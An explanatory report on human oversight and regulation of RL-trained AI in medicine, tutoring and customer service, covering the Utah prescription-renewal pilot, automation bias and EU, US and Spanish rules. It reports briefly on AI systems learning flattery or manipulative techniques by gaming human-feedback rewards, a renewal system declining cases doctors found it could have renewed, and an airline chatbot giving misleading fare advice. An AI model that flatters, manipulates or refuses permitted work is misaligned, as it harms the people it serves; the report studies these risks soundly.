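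The 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients shown on a screen, with data taken from real cases. The first four patients were for practice. For each of the other 12, a doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one addition: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the policy's recommended doses, or the recommended doses with an explanation. The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors chose with the data alone.

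| Addition | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Policy's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| Policy's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

A difference of 90 ml per hour would add up to more than two litres over a day. Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement between doctors, because different doctors saw the same patient under each condition and the team counted changes in either direction.

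The explanation made no clear difference. The policy sorts patients into 750 groups and has one recommendation for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of her group. This could show a doctor why the policy had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose was right for the group. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

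Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment can't show whether the policy's influence was good or bad for patients. It does show that a recommendation changes doctors' decisions even when they are free to override it. Nagendran and colleagues cite other studies on the effect of bad advice. In a study of 50 family doctors, only 10% rejected an AI system's wrong advice about a skin problem. In another, on the choice of antidepressants, explanations did not help clinicians resist deliberately poor recommendations.

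*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 people, mostly from emergency departments and intensive care, and 79% agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. Three-quarters would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. However, attitudes may not predict behaviour well. In the sepsis experiment, doctors who were more sceptical of AI did not choose doses significantly further from those it recommended.

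Skilled customer service agents show a similar pattern. At the software company, the best agents' conversations became slightly worse with the tool, yet these agents followed its suggestions more closely over time.

### Busy reviewers

Reviewers may also be too busy to pay enough attention. In a trial at the online retailer Alibaba, customer service agents handled an average of 2.7 chats at once. The company randomly gave about half of 5,940 newer agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). The paper describes fine-tuning but does not mention RL. Over four weeks, access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but did not change the share of customers (about 38%) who came back with the same problem within three days.

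Among the top-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. These agents used the assistant least, so blind trust is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted their routine, because they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer. The fall in ratings is surprisingly large for a tool they used in about 18% of chats. Part of it may be chance, since agents selected for unusually high ratings tend to score closer to the average later.

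Alibaba's rules fixed what agents could offer, and the assistant didn't change those limits, so customers contacted the company again as often as before. Reaching a person instead of a chatbot does little for a customer if that person isn't allowed to solve the problem.

Simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of these errors but also spoils a share w of the correct decisions. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

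e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Suppose, with invented values, that the system is wrong in 5% of cases (e) and the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs (w). A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lowers the error rate to 2.95%. One who catches only 10%, like the family doctors with the skin problem, raises it to 5.45%. If the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error doubles the error rate to about 1%.

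The review may still be worthwhile if she prevents overdoses and the mistakes she adds only delay a prescription by a day. But c is likely to fall as systems improve, because reviewers see fewer errors and may stop expecting them. Dell'Acqua, cited by Ni and colleagues, found that workers often make less effort when their AI tools get better. To know whether the review protects anyone, a hospital or company has to measure c, which it can do by adding cases with known mistakes to the reviewer's queue.

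### The argument for direct access

In its memorandum, the Utah office argues in detail for letting patients use the system directly. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Researchers have linked about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed. The office concludes that a safety analysis must also count "the marginal harms reduced by improved access". It adds that the usual alternative is less careful than critics imply. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may already supply 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber.

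This argument is strong for a patient whose doctor has retired and whose blood-pressure tablets are about to run out, but weaker for the wider public. The 125,000 deaths include those of people who forgot their tablets or chose to stop taking them. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including the cost. The system also renews only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, so it can't help someone who has never managed to see a doctor. The office admits that missing records matter most in the care of long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

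Utah officials waived legal requirements that would have stopped a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* explains that the patient confirms she is in the state, and the system then checks her prescription history and asks clinical questions. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The system can renew about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It uses a large language model, but the state's memorandum does not specify whether RL was used to train it.

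Doctronic's claims go well beyond its evidence. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. But the AI reached the same diagnosis in only four out of five cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), so the test for a matching plan may have been lenient. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. And agreement with doctors cannot show that the system is safer than they are, because a system that always agreed with them would make the same mistakes.

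### What Utah's reviewers can see

In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the recommendations the first had rejected, and in the end at least one doctor had approved 97%. When the system declined to renew, doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

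At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and about 22 would still lack approval after the second opinion. About 87 other patients would wait for a doctor even though the reviewer thought the system could have renewed the drug.

These figures are encouraging for a first test, but the method favours the system. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They judged recommendations the system had already made, which risks automation bias. Only cases the first doctor questioned got a second opinion, so second opinions could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A fairer test would have independent doctors decide each case before seeing the system's recommendation.

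The reviewers also worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the system doesn't ask about dizziness, the reviewer won't know that the patient nearly fainted last week. A more qualified reviewer would have the same problem without the patient's records or a conversation with her.

The office considered allowing the system to renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free remote appointment. It rejected this as too great a barrier, especially for people without a regular doctor. That reasoning is not convincing, since people without records could take the free appointment. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and note why any decline.

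Doctors will stop reviewing every case after the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Becker's Hospital Review, although *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) refers to the first 250 patients. In the second phase, the company will check 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. If 10 of the next 10,000 renewals were dangerous, the company would check one of the ten on average, and there is a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) that it would check none.

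Even a perfect check of the paperwork would miss harm that appears later. A patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital where nobody knows how she got her prescription. The state says it is tracking safety outcomes and will publish the findings, but somebody has to collect the data. Phoning a random sample of patients two weeks after a renewal would be a cheap way to start.

Someone also has to be responsible for harm the system causes. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet the state found that the company's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Patients who can't judge the system's decisions are unlikely to have considered such terms. The office proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the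 cap for renewals.

### Klarna's partial return to people

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant dealing directly with customers had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The assistant was built with OpenAI, which uses RLHF to train its chat models. Klarna claimed that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to lower quality. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

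Klarna's change of course is better evidence that good early averages can be misleading than that automated service fails in general, because the company kept the assistant. Simple questions may dominate the average, so a customer with a disputed debt or a stolen identity could be badly served without affecting it much. Companies that automate should therefore report results separately for difficult cases.

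### Handing over, holding back and undoing

Most practical designs fall between approval of every decision and full autonomy. One of them is abstention, which means that the system gives no answer when it has too little to go on. The tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied made no suggestions on topics for which it had too little training data. More generally, a system should act alone only if

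p × L < h,

where p is the probability that it is wrong, L is the cost of a mistake, and h is the cost of handing the case to a person, including the delay. If a handover costs £5 and a wrong refund costs £20, the system can act whenever p is below 25%. If a mistake with a medicine does the equivalent of £50,000 of harm, p must be below 0.01%. Few systems can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so the rule works for refunds but not for dangerous drugs.

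For serious harms, designers can use escalation rules, which list in advance the situations that must go to a person however confident the system is. Utah's office proposed such rules for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Before each renewal, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain bleed, new painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list of drugs the system could renew.

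These rules can fail when the patient doesn't recognise the symptom. Someone who doesn't know that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding may honestly answer no when asked about bleeding, so the system should ask about stool colour.

Too many escalations would also bring back the queues the pilot was meant to shorten. Oskowitz said Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. That would help some patients, but it could let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped, so the company should go back to full review after any such change.

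Another option is to allow autonomy only where people can undo a mistake. A teacher can usually correct a tutor's poor hint the next day, for example. For the clot-preventing drugs, Utah's office wanted to limit the first supply to 30 days and require a doctor's visit at about 90 days. This limits how long a bad decision lasts, but a serious bleed in the first month would still be irreversible. Darla and colleagues recommend testing an approach that starts with lower-risk patients, moves to sicker ones later, and lets clinicians override the system.

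Refusing to act can also be unsafe. A patient who runs out of a clot-preventing drug may have a stroke while she waits for an appointment. When no doctor is available, a few days' supply and an urgent review will often be safer than a 90-day renewal or a refusal.

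## What laws and standards require in each sector

Few laws or official standards mention reinforcement learning. Most set requirements based on what a system is for, who uses it and how it changes after launch, so developers have to work out which clauses apply to a reinforcement learning system.

The documents also differ in legal force. Regulators and courts can enforce laws. Technical standards are usually optional, but most manufacturers follow them because regulators accept them as evidence that a product complies with the law. Guidance describes what an authority expects developers to do. Developers can use another approach if it also satisfies the law, and they can ignore guidance that has no basis in law.

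### Doctors' software and patients' software in the United States

In the United States, software can be exempt from medical device law if a qualified person stands between it and the patient. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which software that covers. The software must advise a healthcare professional who can review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice itself, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It also must not analyse medical images or signals.

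The AI Clinician, the RL policy for sepsis, would probably not qualify, so a hospital product built on such a policy would probably count as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that under the January 2026 revision, software for time-critical decisions may fail the review condition, although the FDA still has not clarified which decisions are time-critical. The FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision, according to the National Law Review. Dosing decisions for patients with sepsis are clearly urgent, and the explanations tested on doctors did not give the basis for the dose.

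The exclusion does not cover software for patients or their caregivers. A program that tells a patient how much insulin to inject is a device, though the same calculation might be excluded if only her doctor saw it. This distinction makes sense because the exclusion depends on the reader being able to check the reasoning, although doctors often follow advice without checking it.

The FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for many low-risk tools, such as simple medication reminders. A company could probably sell an app like the one in the Boston trial without showing the FDA the app's policy, its reward or how it explores. That is reasonable for text messages, which can do little harm, but the FDA would also not examine a reward that got patients to open an app without improving their health.

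The gap is larger for general-purpose chatbots. Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the use its maker intends, and a company that offers a language model for every purpose can avoid making medical claims, even though patients will ask it about chest pain. Covington lists consumer-facing tools and AI among the subjects missing from the 2026 guidance.

When a device does need FDA authorisation, most manufacturers show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a trial on patients. The FDA can reject the comparison if the new technology raises different questions of safety. A policy that keeps learning probably would if the existing device uses a fixed formula. The manufacturer would then have to show directly that the new device is safe and effective.

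### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its policy every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA approve a set of future changes when it authorises the device.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA labelled the December 2024 text "nonbinding recommendations", but Congress wrote the plans themselves into law in 2022, so an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer can make the changes covered by its authorised plan without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined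 change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan. The example below is for an invented insulin calculator whose maker wants to retrain the policy every three months.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | New values for the dosing formula, within 10% of the authorised ones |
| Methods for developing, validating and installing them | A held-out test must show, with 95% confidence, that dangerously low blood sugar is no more common than before |
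| Impact assessment | Lower doses could make high blood sugar more common, so staff test for that too |

The Seldonian algorithms' held-out test fits the second part well because the manufacturer sets the limit on harm and the acceptable risk of error before seeing the new policy. Changing the reward, or extending use from adults to children, would fall outside this plan and probably require a new application.

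The plans are harder to use for online learning. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic changes and versions that differ between hospitals or patients, but the manufacturer still has to explain how it will validate them. A calculator that changed its policy every day would have only one day's new cases for each test, too few to show much about rare harm. In practice, the plans are therefore better suited to systems that collect data for months and then update once.

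### European device rules and the standards behind them

The EU's binding Medical Device Regulation sets requirements for devices intended for lay persons, defined as people without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medicine. These devices must work properly given lay persons' skills and the likely variation in their technique and surroundings. The manufacturer must reduce the risk that users handle the device wrongly or misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, the device must also let users check, at the time of use, that it will perform as intended, and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result.

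The last of these rules comes closest to addressing the problem of people who cannot judge a system's decisions. An RL insulin calculator could warn a patient that her glucose sensor has come loose, or that her readings are unlike any in its tests, but it would be hard to give her a way to check that a plausible-looking dose was right. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets the manufacturer argue that no such check is possible.

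A device's risk class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The manufacturer must also supply clinical evidence, which does not always require a new trial.

Manufacturers usually rely on three international standards to show that they have met such requirements. The first, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and reduces any risk above the level it has defined as acceptable. It must try safer design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings. For an RL calculator, the manufacturer must try capping the dose before it relies on a warning in the patient leaflet. The standard does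 not set the acceptable level of risk. It also does not mention exploration, so the manufacturer has to recognise exploration as a source of hazards.

IEC 62304 covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains software. It puts software in class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B if it could contribute to a minor injury, and class C if it could contribute to a serious injury or death. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. Good test results therefore don't lower the class, but a safeguard outside the software can. Higher classes require more detailed design and testing. This approach works well for the faults that disrupted the Oralytics toothbrushing trial, such as blank schedules. It is less suited to a badly chosen reward, because the code can work as specified while the policy learns to do the wrong thing.

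IEC 62366-1, the usability standard, requires the manufacturer to identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause harm, improve the design through early tests, and then test the final version with people like the intended users. The FDA's guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. The tests look for users' mistakes, so they can miss a wrong dose that the software displays and the patient injects as shown. If the policy later changes what patients see, the manufacturer has to decide whether the old test still applies.

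### The NHS and Illinois

England has two further standards for health software, and the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gives them legal force. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, overseen by a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. A hospital cannot rely only on the manufacturer's safety case, because it has to consider its own staff, patients and equipment. This local assessment is valuable for an RL policy, which may have learned from patients elsewhere. But the standards do not specify how much statistical evidence a safety case needs, and they offer little protection to someone who downloads an app without NHS involvement.

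An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars companies from offering or advertising therapy by AI. Professionals can use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

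The Illinois law bans an RL-trained therapist regardless of how it was trained, even if a trial or statistical guarantee supports its use. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot may be exempt even if people use it as a therapist. The ban protects people in distress from untested products, but it would also block a good one and makes evidence harder to collect in the state. For a well-tested system, a supervised pilot like Utah's is better, provided that an independent evaluator measures the harm.

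### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review explains. The 2028 date covers medical devices that need an independent assessment.

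Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to test a high-risk system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. A limit on harm with a stated confidence level would meet this requirement. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so one company could accept a 1% chance of exceeding its limit and another a 20% chance.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must state that level in the instructions for use. Accuracy is easy to define for software that reads X-rays, because each image has a right answer. It is harder to define for a policy that chooses lessons or doses, because the best choice may be unknown even afterwards. A provider could report the average reward instead, but a school would learn more from pupils' results on a later test.

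The same article requires providers of systems that continue to learn after launch to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs ("feedback loops"). Suppose an automated tutor gives a pupil only easy exercises after a bad first day. Her correct answers make easy exercises look suitable, and the tutor collects no data on how she would have done with harder ones, so it never detects its mistake. One remedy is to keep a minimum probability of setting a harder exercise, so the law may in some cases require a developer to build in exploration.

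The feedback clause does not clearly cover a system that stays fixed for a year and then retrains on its own records. Such a system still has a feedback loop, though a slower one, and regulators should treat it the same way as a system that learns continuously.

Detecting such bias may require sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that deploy them, to use these data under strict conditions when other data are not enough. The article also extends to other AI systems, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but it does not require these checks for them.

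The Act also has a version of a change control plan. Under Article 43, a learning system does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. Other changes may require a new assessment if they affect the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the Act.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not require anyone to measure what share of errors these people catch. The July amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now take measures to support staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

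A company that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. It isn't clear whether the changes a policy makes as it keeps learning count as significant. If they never count, an automated tutor could end up with a completely different policy without the company ever having to comply, but if they always count, companies have a reason to stop improving their systems. A sensible reading would allow routine updates under the same reward and limits, and treat a new reward as a significant change.

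Under the amendments, the Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before launch also cover medical devices. Testers need an approved plan and, with few exceptions, participants' informed consent. They must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A developer could use these rules to let a policy explore before the product goes on sale. The rules do not cover exploration after launch, so people who receive the finished product may have less say than test participants did.

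Medical device makers still do not know exactly what they will have to show. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties. Its guidelines on combining the two sets of rules are due a day earlier.

### Tutors and pupils' emotions

The AI Act lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. Evaluating learning outcomes is high-risk even when the purpose is to steer a pupil's learning. This category seems to cover ZPDES, the bandit algorithm in Adaptiv'Math, because it estimates pupils' progress.

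A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a running estimate of one pupil's strengths and weaknesses is probably a profile. The exemption is more likely to cover the online tutoring system whose bandit uses no information about the individual pupil. The Act therefore puts more duties on providers of personalised tutors, even though an unpersonalised policy can be worse for pupils who differ from the majority.

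Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An AI tutor therefore cannot use a webcam to detect boredom and make exercises easier, or receive a reward when pupils look happy. It can still infer frustration from what a pupil types.

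England has no equivalent law, but the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for products used in schools and colleges. These standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers, though schools can also use them to decide what to buy. The department updated them in January 2026, and several of the new expectations apply directly to what an RL system might learn.

- Products should not prolong use to increase engagement or revenue, which rules out session length as a reward.
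- They should not flatter pupils. RLHF can encourage flattery if raters prefer answers that praise them.
- By default, they should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. A reward for getting the next answer right works against this.
- Suppliers should test each new version before release. It is unclear whether a policy that learns overnight is a new version every morning.

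The standards also restrict the data a policy can learn from. Suppliers should not train models on pupils' work without permission from the copyright owner or, if the owner is a child, from a parent or guardian. They also need a lawful basis for training on personal data. A company that wants to train a policy on old tutoring sessions must therefore think about permission when it first collects the records.

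The department expects tests with a realistic range of users, a risk assessment, and "robust and transparent evidence" for any claims. Suppliers should also publish a plan for monitoring the product's impact on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure. But the department does not ask for a randomised trial or set a minimum improvement in learning. The details are still developing, and AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* says the department is working with the University of Oxford on practical examples.

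The standards cover only generative AI, so an RL system that selects from exercises written by teachers falls outside them, even if it is rewarded for the time pupils spend on screen. A school could still reasonably ask its supplier to meet them.

Both the EU and England allow products to look for signs of distress. England's Department for Education expects products to detect late-night use, sudden increases in requests for help and references to self-harm, and to alert the school's safeguarding lead when necessary. The EU ban on emotion recognition in education would not prevent this if the signs come from text and patterns of use.

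### Customer service and the right to a person

Customer service agents are usually not high-risk under the AI Act, with exceptions such as systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set prices for life or health insurance. The main duty for an ordinary chat agent is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The company does not have to tell customers what the agent was rewarded for, such as closing conversations.

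The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies to customer service. It covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on the ban, which are among the few official documents to mention RL, that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. An agent that wears customers down until they give up on a £12 refund would probably not cause significant harm in the legal sense, but one that talks people out of disputing large debts might.

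Spain goes further, giving customers a right to reach a person. Its Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) prohibits companies from using automated systems as the only form of customer service. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point from the start of the interaction, and companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor.

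Ley 10/2025 on customer service covers energy, water, transport and postal companies of any size, with special rules for telecoms and finance. Other companies must comply if they have at least 250 workers, an annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The company bears the burden of proving that it complied. The law took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to CAEB's *Monlex informa sobre Ley 10/2025 de atención al cliente*.

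The right to reach a person is a good remedy for an agent with the wrong reward. The option must be in the main menu, so a customer does not have to persuade the chatbot to transfer her. But the right does not help customers who believe a wrong answer and never ask for help. The law requires banks to answer calls promptly, but their own rules set no three-minute limit, even though their customers may have the most to lose.

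Spain also changed its unfair competition law. A company now acts unfairly if it targets an individual consumer with a message personalised by automated decision-making without disclosing the parameters it used. A contextual bandit that chooses offers based on a customer's past purchases appears to fall under this rule. Companies may dispute whether "parameters" includes the reward, but an explanation that lists the customer's age and purchases without mentioning the goal of higher sales would leave out the most useful information.

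Elsewhere in the EU, rights to deal with a person are narrower. Data protection law lets people ask for human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. Since June 2026, a directive has also let consumers ask for human intervention when they buy financial services at a distance from a seller that uses online tools such as chatbots.

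### Moffatt v. Air Canada

When no special rule applies, customers depend on ordinary liability law. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is one example.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

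Moffatt also phoned the airline, and a representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying later. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for a partial refund on 17 November and wrote to the airline repeatedly over the next three months. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then claimed $880 at the tribunal without a lawyer.

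The tribunal treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it had not taken reasonable care. He also had to show that he had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. Finally, Air Canada relied on contract terms but did not produce them.

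Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $670.88, but two $10 errors reduced them. The tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, not $1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto with taxes and charges comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

The *Moffatt* decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regards it as an incremental step because earlier cases dealt with automated tools that people had programmed in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is impossible to tell whether it used RL, but the reasoning would apply either way.

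For non-expert users, the most useful point in Moffatt v. Air Canada is that a customer can reasonably believe what a company's chatbot tells her. But the tribunal did not decide what a company must show to prove it was careful, because Air Canada offered no evidence of care. A company with thorough tests and a low error rate might persuade another tribunal that it had been careful, and the customer would then have to pay for a rare mistake. Moffatt waited 15 months after applying for the refund. Few people would do that over £12, so liability gives companies little reason to prevent small errors, even when they affect thousands of customers.

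Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must take into account the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after launch, so a company cannot escape liability just because its policy learned the dangerous behaviour later. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. It would therefore help a patient who received a harmful dose much more than a customer who received the wrong fare.

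### The rules by sector

| Sector and rule | Status | Evidence demanded | Main gap for RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: US device law | Binding, with nonbinding guidance | Equivalence to an existing device, or direct evidence of safety and effectiveness | General-purpose chatbots and low-risk apps |
| Health: US change control plans | Optional, with legal force once authorised | Planned changes, test methods and impact assessment | Daily updates leave few cases to test |
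| Health: EU device rules | Binding | Clinical evidence and a design suited to lay persons | Patients still cannot check a plausible dose |
| Health: ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and IEC 62366-1 | Standards that serve as evidence of compliance | Records of risks, software development and user tests | A bad reward can pass through correct code |
| Health: DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Binding | Hazard log and clinical safety case | No set level of statistical proof |
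| Health: Illinois therapy law | Binding | None can justify therapy by AI alone | Chatbots that do not claim to offer therapy |
| Health and education: EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 August 2028 for devices and 2 December 2027 for education | Tests against preset thresholds, declared accuracy, control of feedback loops and human oversight | No set thresholds, and unclear treatment of learned changes |
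| Education: EU ban on inferring emotions | Binding since February 2025 | None, because the use is illegal | Emotions inferred from text |
| Education: Department for Education standards (England) | Voluntary guidance | User tests, risk assessment and support for claims | Tutors that do not use generative AI |
| Customer service: EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | A design that tells people they are dealing with AI | No disclosure of the reward |
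| Customer service: Spain's Law 10/2025 | Binding, with until 28 December 2026 to adapt | Proof that customers can reach a person quickly | No test of the chatbot's accuracy |
| Customer service: negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | Binding law, applied in a small-claims decision | Reasonable care, if a customer sues | Small losses that nobody pursues |
| All sectors: EU Product Liability Directive | Binding for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Proof by the injured person of a defect and the harm it caused | Purely financial losses |

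## Whether past records and simulated users can show that a policy is safe

If past records or simulated users could show that a policy is safe, developers would not have to try untested policies on people. Hospitals already have thousands of records, and a company can run simulated conversations overnight. Supporters of statistical guarantees usually test new policies on such records. Supporters of trials accept the records as a first check but doubt that they are enough to show that a policy is safe.

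### Reweighting old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would do from records of decisions made under another one. Many methods use importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

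V = (w<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>R<sub>N</sub>)/N.

V is the estimated value of the new policy, N is the number of patients, R<sub>i</sub> is the total reward for patient i, and w<sub>i</sub> is her weight. The weight has one factor for each of her T decisions:

w = [π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>)] × … × [π(a<sub>T</sub> | s<sub>T</sub>)/π<sub>0</sub>(a<sub>T</sub> | s<sub>T</sub>)].

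Each factor is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. Suppose doctors raise the dose for 20% of patients in some state and the new policy would raise it for 60%. A record with a raised dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a record without one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. After reweighting, raised doses make up 60% of the records for that state, as they would under the new policy.

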